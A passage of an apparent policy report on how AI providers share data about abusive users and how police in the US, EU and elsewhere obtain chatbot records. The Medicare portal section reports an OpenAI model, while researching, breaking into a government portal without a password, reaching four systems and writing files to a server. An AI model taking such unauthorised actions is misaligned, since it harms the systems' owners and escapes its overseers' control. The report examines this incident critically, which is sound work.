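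The Act is now due to expire on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul wants any long renewal to come with limits on the government's cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. If the Act lapses, companies can still share under other laws, but cautious lawyers will have more reason to advise against it.

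### European privacy law and competition law

Under the GDPR, the European provider could again rely on its legitimate interest in security, as long as it needed to share the data and the operator's interests did not outweigh its own. Sending one server address to a company the operator had also used would be fairly easy to justify, and much easier than sending every suspicious customer's email address to a dozen competitors. To send personal data outside the EU, the provider would also have to meet the GDPR's rules on international transfers.

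Reporting a crime to police is a clearer case. The GDPR's preamble recognises that a company can have a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime and sending the authorities the relevant personal data, in individual cases or in several connected with the same crime. The *Meta* judgment doesn't conflict with this, because it concerned collecting data in advance to help police, whereas here the company discovers a crime in records it already holds.

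The GDPR also limits the records companies can keep of criminal offences, so a permanent shared list of suspected hackers would be legally risky in Europe. The private matching methods described earlier would reveal less, but the companies would still need a legal ground to use them.

Competition law may also be a problem, because AI providers compete for the same customers. Regulators may object if providers exchange prices, customer lists or product plans, or if they agree to refuse the same customer. It is safer for a provider to send only security data and let each recipient decide what to do. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements were built with antitrust rules in mind.

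### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account and staff had then reviewed it. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", so the company did not tell police.

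About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a summary of press reports by a law firm critical of OpenAI. OpenAI also argued that reporting users too readily could distress young people when officers arrived unannounced. That harm is real, but it has to be weighed against cases where a visit might have prevented a killing.

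O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. The company also promised direct contacts for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) keeps the test of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" but applies it more flexibly, with help from mental health and behavioural experts.

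The attacker also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI found it only after the authorities released her name, and shared it with police. If a company can miss a banned user's second account on its own service, it will have more trouble recognising a person another company has banned.

The dispute continued after the policy changes. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting police, and DW reported that the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient." Seven families have sued OpenAI, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026), and The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that the province wants changes to federal criminal law. In September, the provincial privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its practices and the attacker's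 interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

A looser threshold for sharing data about violence is little help in most hacking investigations, because copying an engineering firm's files doesn't put anyone in imminent physical danger, though sabotaging a hospital or water utility might. When police approach it first, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process unless it believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious physical injury. It received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

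OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that emergency requests rose to 28 in the first half of 2026. It does not give the number of times OpenAI contacted police on its own initiative, the figure that would show how the new criteria work. It does list 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the same six months. US law requires those reports, but no comparable law requires companies to report a customer who is hacking someone.

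### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had no customer to protect. On 18 June 2026, one of its own models was researching public healthcare costs when it got into the Medicare statistics portal, which publishes data about the national health insurance scheme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the model found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It reached four government systems in all.

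OpenAI said the model had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither side found evidence that it had reached patients' records.

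The delay had several causes:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority |
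| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

About two months of the 84-day wait passed before OpenAI noticed. It then spent almost four weeks preparing a notification because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI has said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That seems right, since even a two-line warning in August would have let the agency save its server logs. If the agency had kept those logs for only 60 days, they would have expired on 17 August.

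The government then took another 12 days to ask for details. A public inbox that staff check once a day is a poor place to report a break-in, and OpenAI could have contacted the Signals Directorate as well. No privacy law prevented Altman from telling the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, about the breach, but Bot Mutiny also relays a report that the two met earlier in September and that, according to Marles, Altman did not mention it.

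### Sharing signals about child abuse

Social media companies have more experience sharing signals about users. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that fights online child abuse, launched the Lantern programme in 2023. When a participating company finds an account that breaks its rules on child exploitation, it can upload signals such as an email address, a username or the hash of an image. Other companies check these against their own services, review any matches and decide separately whether to act.

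In Lantern's pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses that Meta used to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, pages and profiles. The Tech Coalition's report for 2024 found that companies had uploaded about a million signals since Lantern started and had acted against roughly 100,000 accounts that year. These figures show that competitors can share signals on a large scale, but not how many of the accounts belonged to innocent people or how many the companies would have found anyway.

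AI providers would find it harder to run a programme like Lantern for hacking. Possessing a known image of child abuse is illegal almost everywhere, and providers can identify exact copies by their hash. But a request for a model to scan a network may come from a criminal, a student or the network's owner. The Forum could still publish annual totals, as Lantern does, and both could add the share of matches that reviewers rejected.

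### The case against wide sharing

A wrongful ban does more damage when other companies copy it. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts and sends their identifiers to five competitors, and 2% belong to innocent users. If every competitor bans its matches without checking, up to 20 people could lose access to all six services. A programmer whose job depends on these tools could lose work.

People wrongly banned because of another company's warning may have no useful appeal. OpenAI reviews appeals against its own bans, but a successful appeal doesn't automatically restore an account at another company, and the user may never learn why the second company acted. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his son's genitals for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. If Google had shared his email address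 as a warning, he might have had to argue his innocence with several companies.

Recipients should therefore treat a shared signal as a reason to review an account, and ban the account only if they find evidence on their own service. The sender should also issue a correction when it reverses a ban. Both steps would take little effort, though companies would need to record where each signal came from and who received it.

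Voluntary reports can also let police see private conversations without a judge's approval. The US Constitution's limits on searches mostly don't apply when a company searches its own systems on its own initiative, but they can apply if the company is effectively acting for police. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have been more lenient, but a provider that forwards flagged chats that no employee has read could complicate a later prosecution.

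A provider can often help without sharing any conversations. In the invented case, the US provider could tell the engineering firm that someone had copied its files, give police the operator's server address, and preserve the session. Police would then know which records to ask for, and a judge could decide whether to let police read them.

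## What can a court order obtain from an AI provider?

US police who know which account they want to investigate can get its records in stages, and they need stronger grounds to get more private records. Suppose the engineering firm in the invented case were also in the United States, so police needed no help from another government.

Police would start with a preservation request, which doesn't need a judge's approval. Under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, a provider that receives one must save its existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if police renew the request. If police sent a request to the US provider on 12 October, two days before its 30-day log of the break-in expired, the provider would have to keep that log until 10 January 2027, or until 10 April with a renewal. The request would not cover anything the operator typed afterwards.

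*The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account*, from the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that police can have a company copy an entire account without a warrant or any grounds for suspicion. That is a real intrusion, but without that copy, evidence in logs that expire after 30 days may be lost before a judge can consider the case.

To see the records, police need one of three legal demands:

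| Demand | What police must show | What it would yield from the log of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | That the records are relevant; usually no judge reviews it first | Name, address, payment details, session times, network addresses |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Also the time and identifier of each request, the key identifier, the client software and the model version |
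| Search warrant | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | Also the prompts, outputs, uploaded files, and tool calls with their results |

Even a subpoena could obtain records showing that the account was active while the intruder was in the firm's network. Police would need the exact request times to match individual commands to connections in the firm's logs, and a warrant to read the commands.

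Some fields are hard to place in these categories. The Act defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A safety flag such as "possible unauthorised access" describes what the user was doing, and a hash lets police confirm a guess about what the user typed. A careful prosecutor would seek a warrant for both.

OpenAI requires at least a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant for content, and Microsoft has a similar rule for all its services. OpenAI tells users about a government demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice. It sometimes tells them about preservation requests too. An operator who was notified could wipe the rented server the same day, so police would want a court order forbidding notice.

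Police may also have trouble specifying the account. OpenAI wants requests to "unambiguously identify" the account, but the firm's logs might contain only a server address. OpenAI (2026) warns civil litigants that it may be unable to find accounts from names, IP addresses or phone numbers alone. If the same is true of police requests, even a valid warrant might produce nothing.

OpenAI serves its users in the European Economic Area through an Irish company. It requires Irish police to have a judicially authorised order for any user data, even the name on an account, which US police could get with a subpoena. It honours preservation requests from Irish police under Irish and EU law, but its policy sets no fixed preservation period.

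### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

The Stored Communications Act applies to two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive messages, as email does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, as cloud storage does. Congress wrote these definitions in 1986, and no court appears to have settled whether a chatbot company fits either.

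Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that it fits at least one. Pfefferkorn points out that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and information typed into web forms as content, and it is hard to see why a prompt should be different.

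The federal government seems to agree, because the application for the first known ChatGPT warrant cited the Act. Pfefferkorn cautions that the agent may have just reused a template written for email. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a 2026 conference panel thought many chatbots were probably both kinds of service, but accepted that a court could disagree because the definitions are outdated.

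Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* takes the opposite view, that consumer chatbots probably fall outside the Act. It cites the order for 20 million chats in the publishers' lawsuit. But OpenAI was the defendant in that case, so the order is weak evidence of what police can demand when investigating a user.

A California appeals court decision from July 2024 is a more serious problem for Pfefferkorn's argument. The court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act's protections because they could use customers' content for their own business purposes. Pell and Salgado (2024) warned that this reasoning would let platforms disclose or even sell users' communications. The same reasoning could also mean that the Act doesn't cover AI providers that train models on conversations. California's Supreme Court later agreed to review the decision.

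If the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover a provider, it doesn't stop the provider from volunteering prompts to police or require police to get a warrant for them. Users would have to rely on the Constitution, other privacy laws and the provider's own promises. But the provider could ignore investigators' preservation requests, because section 2703(f) binds only the services the Act covers.

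Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* notes that the Act may prohibit AI providers from handing over users' communications in response to a civil subpoena. If so, the engineering firm that was attacked could sue the unknown operator and seek the name on the account, but it could not use a subpoena to make the provider disclose the prompts.

The kind of service a provider offers can also matter, because a customer of a remote computing service can consent to the release of content. A company whose API key was stolen might therefore let the provider give police, without a warrant, every request made with the key.

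### The privacy of a prompt

Regardless of what the Act covers, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search. The main obstacle to applying it to prompts is the third-party doctrine, under which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a customer's bank records in 1976. Applied broadly, it would leave almost everything on a company's servers without Fourth Amendment protection.

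Courts have since narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a privacy interest in emails stored with a provider, and that the government needs a warrant to read them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. It reasoned that people can hardly avoid carrying a phone, and that the records reveal a great deal about their lives.

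On 29 June 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained about two hours of location data from Google. The government argued that this data differed from the location records a mobile network collects whenever someone uses a phone, because the suspect had chosen to turn the tracking feature on. The Court rejected this argument six to three, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

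Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, argue that *Chatrie* and *Warshak* together protect prompts. In *Chatrie*, the Court compared location history to "a personal journal" and to emails and documents that users regard as their own even when stored on Google's servers. A chat log fits that description better than a list of coordinates. But *Chatrie* is about location, so Suarez and Mieczkowski rely on *Warshak* to protect written content.

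The argument against a privacy interest is that users decide what to type. In the copyright case against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein contrasted ChatGPT users with people whose phones had been tapped, because the users "voluntarily submitted their communications" (Mondaq, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude were not confidential, partly because users accept a privacy policy that lets the provider collect them (Rome, *AI and Privilege*).

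Neither judge decided whether police need a warrant. *Heppner* concerned attorney-client privilege, and investigators had seized the 31 documents at issue from the defendant's home. An email to a friend isn't privileged either, but under *Warshak* the government still needs a warrant to get it from the provider.

The Perkins Coie panel warned that a court might recognize a weaker claim to privacy when a user relies on several layers of agents or third-party plug-ins, because more companies can see the data. That could apply to an operator who used a reseller relay. The operator would also have a much weaker claim to privacy in files stolen from the firm than in the instructions typed alongside them.

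In May 2026, before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal ruling on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. This question matters most when a provider doesn't insist on a warrant. According to Pfefferkorn, the policy of xAI, which makes Grok, mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which it requires for content. The FBI still got a warrant for a known suspect's Grok prompts.

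A warrant is also hard for a user to stop. In June 2026 Richard Kim, a former chief executive charged with defrauding investors, asked a New York federal court to quash a warrant for his ChatGPT records, arguing that it was too broad and would expose his defence strategy. Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond while she considered his request (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). She then refused to quash the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later.

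The same month, a New York state judge quashed a civil litigant's subpoena for an OpenAI user's chats because they were legal research prepared for the lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

### The first known ChatGPT warrant

The first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data came from the child-safety case mentioned earlier, an investigation of child abuse sites on the dark web. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported the warrant in October 2025, after a court in Maine unsealed it.

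An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the sites' administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the results. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The administrator also pasted a poem about "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. Both were unrelated to the crimes but unusual enough to identify an account.

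The warrant, which prosecutors obtained in September, identified the account by the *Star Trek* prompt, its approximate date of 18 April 2025, and ChatGPT's responses. According to the Congressional Research Service, it ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, login credentials, session histories and IP addresses for that month. It also covered other conversations and payment data (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*). OpenAI returned an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

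Accounts differ on how much this helped. The warrant application stated that investigators knew the suspect only by an online username. But Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that the government believed it already knew who he was and had asked for no identifying data. The warrant did cover identifying data, contrary to that report, but the government may well have had a suspect by then.

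The criminal complaint relied on what the administrator had told the agent about himself, including where he had lived, a favourite restaurant, and being too overweight to join the military. Military recruiters confirmed that a man they had interviewed matched the detail about his weight. The clues pointed to a 36-year-old who had worked at a US air base in Germany. Abdalla credits the request to OpenAI with helping to solve the case, but the public evidence doesn't show that the spreadsheet did more than confirm an identification investigators had made by other means.

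### Starting from a prompt

Pfefferkorn calls warrants like this one, which start from a prompt rather than a suspect, "reverse prompt warrants". Investigators have reason to seek them when an attack is split between providers, because they often have text from one stage but no account for the next. If police had read the US provider's log and suspected that the operator had sorted the files on another American company's model, they could use such a warrant to ask that company which account had uploaded documents with the same internal file names.

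Critics compare such requests with two kinds of warrant that Google has received for years. A keyword warrant requires the company to identify everyone who searched for certain terms, and a location or "geofence" warrant everyone who was near a certain place. Both involve searching the records of many innocent people to find one suspect. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a warrant for everyone who looked up an address where a fire was later set. The results could include party guests and a pizza delivery driver as well as the arsonist.

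Google fought one such demand in secret. In 2023, the Justice Department sought the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google called the demand "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026).

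These requests can also multiply quickly. Pfefferkorn notes that geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants Google received. Google eventually moved location histories onto users' devices, where it could no longer search them. An AI provider can't do this as easily because its servers have to process each prompt, but it can delete the prompt afterwards.

Pfefferkorn considers the Maine warrant properly limited. It sought one account that had entered a specific prompt and received specific, lengthy responses, so a false match was very unlikely. OpenAI apparently accepted this description as sufficient. A demand for everyone who had asked ChatGPT how to scan a network would be far broader.

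Courts have not agreed on the limits of keyword and geofence warrants. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in search history under the state constitution and held that courts must examine keyword warrants especially closely because searches involve free expression. It still allowed the evidence because police had acted in good faith. A federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Smith* (2024), holding that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended warrant the Fourth Amendment prohibits.

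In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court left it to the lower court to decide whether the warrant itself was valid. Google had narrowed the results in several steps, giving police more detail about fewer people each time. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled the search unlawful because no judge supervised those steps.

Her objection suggests a reasonable procedure for hacking cases. Police would submit a short range of dates and text that few outsiders could have, such as the hacked firm's internal file names. The provider would first report only the number of matching accounts, and a judge would then decide whether police could learn who owned them. The firm could list its employees' accounts so that the provider could exclude them.

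### How many requests providers receive

Police demands to OpenAI have increased quickly, though from a very low level. The figures in brackets in this table are the number of requests that led to disclosure. OpenAI's headline figures for 2026 count only the requests, not how many led to disclosure.

| Provider and period | Non-content | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) |
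| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) |

OpenAI received about eleven times as many content requests in the first half of 2026 as it had 18 months earlier. The table leaves out emergency requests and cases in which OpenAI contacts police on its own initiative. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

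Anthropic received two content requests covering eight accounts and seven preservation requests covering 29. These numbers are very low for a company whose models appear in so many documented attacks. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the following six months, though for violations of all kinds. Very few hacking investigations seem to reach the point where police ask for the prompts.

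The figures could miss some relevant demands, however. Neither company breaks down its counts by type of crime, and both leave out national security demands, which US law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 of these in the second half of 2025. If an attacker used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, police would send the demand to AWS, and it would not appear in Anthropic's figures.

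Police often don't need to get chatbot conversations from an AI company, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The article cites a Washington Post review that found such conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In one vandalism case, the suspect gave police the passcode to a phone that held incriminating ChatGPT conversations.

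More detailed transparency reports from AI providers would show how far investigations get. Anthropic counts subpoenas and court orders together as non-content requests, so outsiders can't tell how often police obtained connection logs and how often they got only a name. Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, covers subpoenas, court orders and warrants separately in its *Transparency Report*.

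## How do investigators obtain records from another country, and how long does it take?

In the original version of the invented case, the engineering firm is in country B and its attacker used a US provider. Suppose country B is an EU member, and its police have found traces of the US provider's coding agent on the firm's network. A judge in country B can't send officers to search a company in California, so the police have to ask the US government for help or use a treaty or law that lets them approach the company directly.

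### A request from police officer to foreign court and back

Mutual legal assistance is the traditional route. For the operator's prompts, it would work roughly like this:

1. A police officer has the US provider preserve the session, then asks a prosecutor to request it.
2. The prosecutor writes down the facts, the suspected crimes, the records wanted and the reasons for thinking the provider has them. A translator puts the request into English.
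3. Country B's central authority, usually an office in the justice ministry, checks the request and sends it to the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs.
4. Lawyers there compare it with the treaty and US law. If something is missing, they send questions back along the same path.
5. A US prosecutor asks a federal judge for a search warrant.
6. The provider gives the records to the US authorities, who send them back through the two central authorities.

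A request can stall at step 4 over dual criminality, a condition in many treaties that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Hacking and extortion easily meet it. Sorting documents isn't a crime in itself, so a prosecutor who wants records of the sorting session should describe it as part of the extortion. Requests about speech are less likely to meet the condition, because US law protects many statements that other countries punish.

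US judges also require probable cause before they let anyone read prompts. A prosecutor in country B may be used to a lower standard, or to judges who already have the case file. To show probable cause, the prosecutor needs more than a general suspicion that hackers use chatbots. A match between the operator's server address and the firm's logs would help a great deal.

Translation adds time in both directions. Commands are the same in any language, but a court in country B may need a certified translation of every prompt it relies on.

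Even a well-written request may wait behind thousands of others. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request, though some took considerably longer. The group blamed too few staff and an outdated process, among other things.

The newest European figures show how many authorities complain about delays, but not how long requests take. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, surveyed judicial authorities about their work in 2024 for Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026). Of those in the EU, 73% listed the length of the procedure among their three main problems with requests to countries outside the Union. Only 14% listed the difficulty of drafting requests, including showing probable cause. That figure may understate drafting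 problems, because respondents could choose only three problems and a badly drafted request also takes longer.

Because of these delays, records are often gone before investigators request them. In the same survey, 41% of EU respondents had asked a foreign company for data that was already gone, 16% had made requests without encountering this problem, and 43% had made no such requests. About 72% of those who had made requests were therefore too late at least once. That percentage is imprecise because the survey had only 63 detailed responses, but the problem is clearly common.

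Probably few of these requests concerned AI providers. When Europol asked EU police officers which online services mattered most to their investigations, 8% included AI platforms for 2024, up from none for 2023. Many prosecutors will therefore be requesting a chatbot's or coding agent's logs for the first time, with no successful request from a colleague to use as a model.

### Asking the company directly

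Police often avoid the formal procedure by asking a foreign company to cooperate voluntarily. In Europol and Eurojust's report, 57% of EU officers said they used this type of request most, compared with 14% for mutual legal assistance. Eight large online companies, including Google and Meta, granted an average of 76% of EU requests in 2024.

Voluntary requests mostly yield subscriber data and other metadata. US law generally forbids a covered company to give content to a foreign government without US legal process, except in emergencies. A company can also refuse a voluntary request. Fourteen of the 27 EU countries expressly permit their police to make such requests, four don't, and nine have no clear rule. Country B's prosecutor should check Country B's rule first, because a court might exclude evidence that police had no power to collect.

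Inside the EU, a prosecutor can use a European Investigation Order to ask another member state to obtain evidence. The rules normally allow 30 days to accept the order and another 90 to carry it out. A quarter of the judicial authorities surveyed complained that countries don't always meet these deadlines. Denmark and Ireland don't take part, and many US technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

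### The faster routes and the data they cover

Several newer instruments shorten the formal procedure or avoid it. They differ in which data they cover, and most were not written with AI providers in mind.

| Instrument | Data covered | Time limit | Would it cover an AI provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Preservation of any stored data; quick disclosure of limited traffic data | Preservation for at least 60 days | Yes, for preservation |
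| Second Additional Protocol, not in force | Subscriber data from companies; traffic data through governments; any stored data in emergencies | 30 days for a company to supply subscriber data before police turn to other measures | Probably, but the definition is old |
| US agreements with the UK and Australia | Content, metadata and live interception | None in the agreements | Almost certainly |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Stored content, metadata and subscriber data | 10 days, or 8 hours in emergencies | Often, if storing data is central to the service |
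| UN Convention against Cybercrime, not in force | Stored data of all kinds, through governments | No general deadline for disclosure | Probably, under a similar definition |

### The Budapest Convention and its new protocol

The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on cybercrime, gained its 82nd party in May 2026 (CADE Project, *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime*, 2026). Each party must run a contact point that is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, so Country B's contact point could call its US counterpart on a Saturday night and ask it to have the session preserved.

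The preservation must last at least 60 days, to give the requesting country time to send a formal request. After that request arrives, the data must stay preserved until the receiving country decides on it. For hacking, a country can't refuse preservation for lack of dual criminality. The duty covers stored computer data generally, so it applies whether or not an AI provider counts as a "service provider".

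Article 30, a little-known rule, applies when the US authorities are preserving traffic data about a particular communication and discover that a company in another country helped transmit it. They must then quickly give country B enough information to identify that company. This could reveal, within days, a foreign VPN or reseller relay between the operator and the US provider.

But it probably wouldn't expose the European provider. The operator downloaded the firm's files and later uploaded them elsewhere, so the second provider didn't transmit the first communication. The drafters in 2001 were thinking of an attacker who hides behind several networks, rather than one who moves results from one service to another.

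The convention's Second Additional Protocol would let police get subscriber data directly from a company in another member country. Governments could also obtain subscriber and traffic data for each other through a simpler procedure. The government receiving a request would make reasonable efforts to serve the company within 45 days, then order it to answer within 20 days for subscriber data or 45 days for traffic data. Traffic data could therefore take 90 days even if these time limits were met. Content would still normally require mutual legal assistance.

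Police can't use the protocol yet. It needs five ratifications, and only four of its 52 signatories have ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. Costa Rica became the fourth in April 2026. The United States has signed the protocol but hasn't ratified it, so country B couldn't use it with the US provider even if another country became the fifth to ratify.

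The protocol's direct orders apply only to service providers. The convention defines these as companies that let users communicate through a computer system, and companies that process or store data for such a service or its users. An AI provider easily fits this definition if "communicate" includes exchanging messages with a machine, but that question is unsettled, as it is under the US statute.

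### US agreements with Britain and Australia

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the US government make agreements with other countries that lift its ban on providers giving content to their authorities. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. If the engineering firm were British, a British judge could order the US provider to hand over the prompts without a US judge's approval. A British order for stored data normally gives a company seven days to comply.

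The agreement with Britain covers companies that give the public the ability to communicate, or to process or store computer data. An AI provider processes computer data when it answers a prompt, so it should qualify even if a court decided that chatting with a model isn't communication. This definition fits AI providers much better than the Budapest Convention's does.

The agreement also requires the suspected crime to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Britain's basic offence of unauthorised access carries a maximum of only two, so police would need to rely on the extortion or a more serious hacking offence. They can't use the agreement to target US citizens or people in the United States, and would need mutual legal assistance if they discovered that the operator was American.

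British authorities had made just over 20,000 requests under the agreement by October 2024, while the United States had made 63, according to the US Justice Department. The British requests show that the agreement works on a large scale, but most were for live interception, so they are weaker evidence of how well it works for old logs.

The EU has no such agreement. It was still negotiating one with the United States in June 2026, according to *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026).

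### The EU's ten-day orders

Country B's best new tool is the EU's e-Evidence Regulation. It has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. An authority in country B can send a European Production Order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another EU country, wherever the data is stored. The company has 10 days to produce the records, or 8 hours in an emergency, which means an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, including through an attack on critical infrastructure. Theft from an engineering firm wouldn't normally qualify as an emergency.

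Country B's prosecutor could order subscriber data, and data needed only to identify a user, without a judge's approval. A judge would have to approve an order for prompts or other metadata. Those orders are also limited to crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or are on a list that includes attacks on information systems, so the break-in should qualify.

In some cases, the country where the company has its representative must also receive notice and may object, for example to protect a journalist's sources or prevent a manifest breach of fundamental rights. In those cases, the company waits until the end of the ten days unless that country approves sooner. A company that ignores orders can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

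Which AI services the regulation covers is less certain. The regulation applies to a company that doesn't connect users with each other if the company stores or processes data for them and storage is a defining part of its service. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots as an example, but adds that the meaning of "defining part" is unclear and that each service needs its own assessment.

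A provider whose chatbot saves years of conversations and uploaded files would struggle to claim that storage is incidental. If the European provider in the invented case works this way, the regulation probably covers it. A provider that only answers API calls and keeps a 30-day security log has a stronger claim, since its customers aren't using it to store anything. Coverage is also doubtful for a coding agent that keeps its session history on the user's own machine. The services that attackers use for the technical part of an intrusion may therefore be the hardest to bring under the regulation.

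The regulation has also had an uneven start. In March 2026, the European Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported fully adopting the accompanying directive, which requires companies to designate someone to receive orders, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). When the regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries. Salgado and colleagues warned that without a designated recipient, a prosecutor might not know where to send an order.

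Before the launch, companies also told Europol and Eurojust that the new computer system's file size limit was too low. This could be a problem for the European provider, which would have to send several thousand uploaded documents as well as the prompts. Some companies were considering ending voluntary disclosure once orders became mandatory. Danish police, who rely on voluntary disclosure and can't use the new orders, could then wait longer than before.

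### The UN convention and the objections to it

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually help with countries outside the Budapest Convention, such as China and Russia. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Its rules on preservation and contact points are similar to Budapest's, and it covers electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, but *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported on 4 December that it had three. Ninety-six countries have signed it, but the United States has not.

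Human rights groups object mainly to its breadth. Each country sets its own sentences, so a government that punishes criticism of its leader with five years in prison could call such criticism a serious crime and ask for a user's prompts.

The convention's safeguards include a statement that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights. A country may also refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. But a country that shares the requesting government's views can choose not to refuse, so users' protection would depend heavily on where their provider keeps its records and who governs there.

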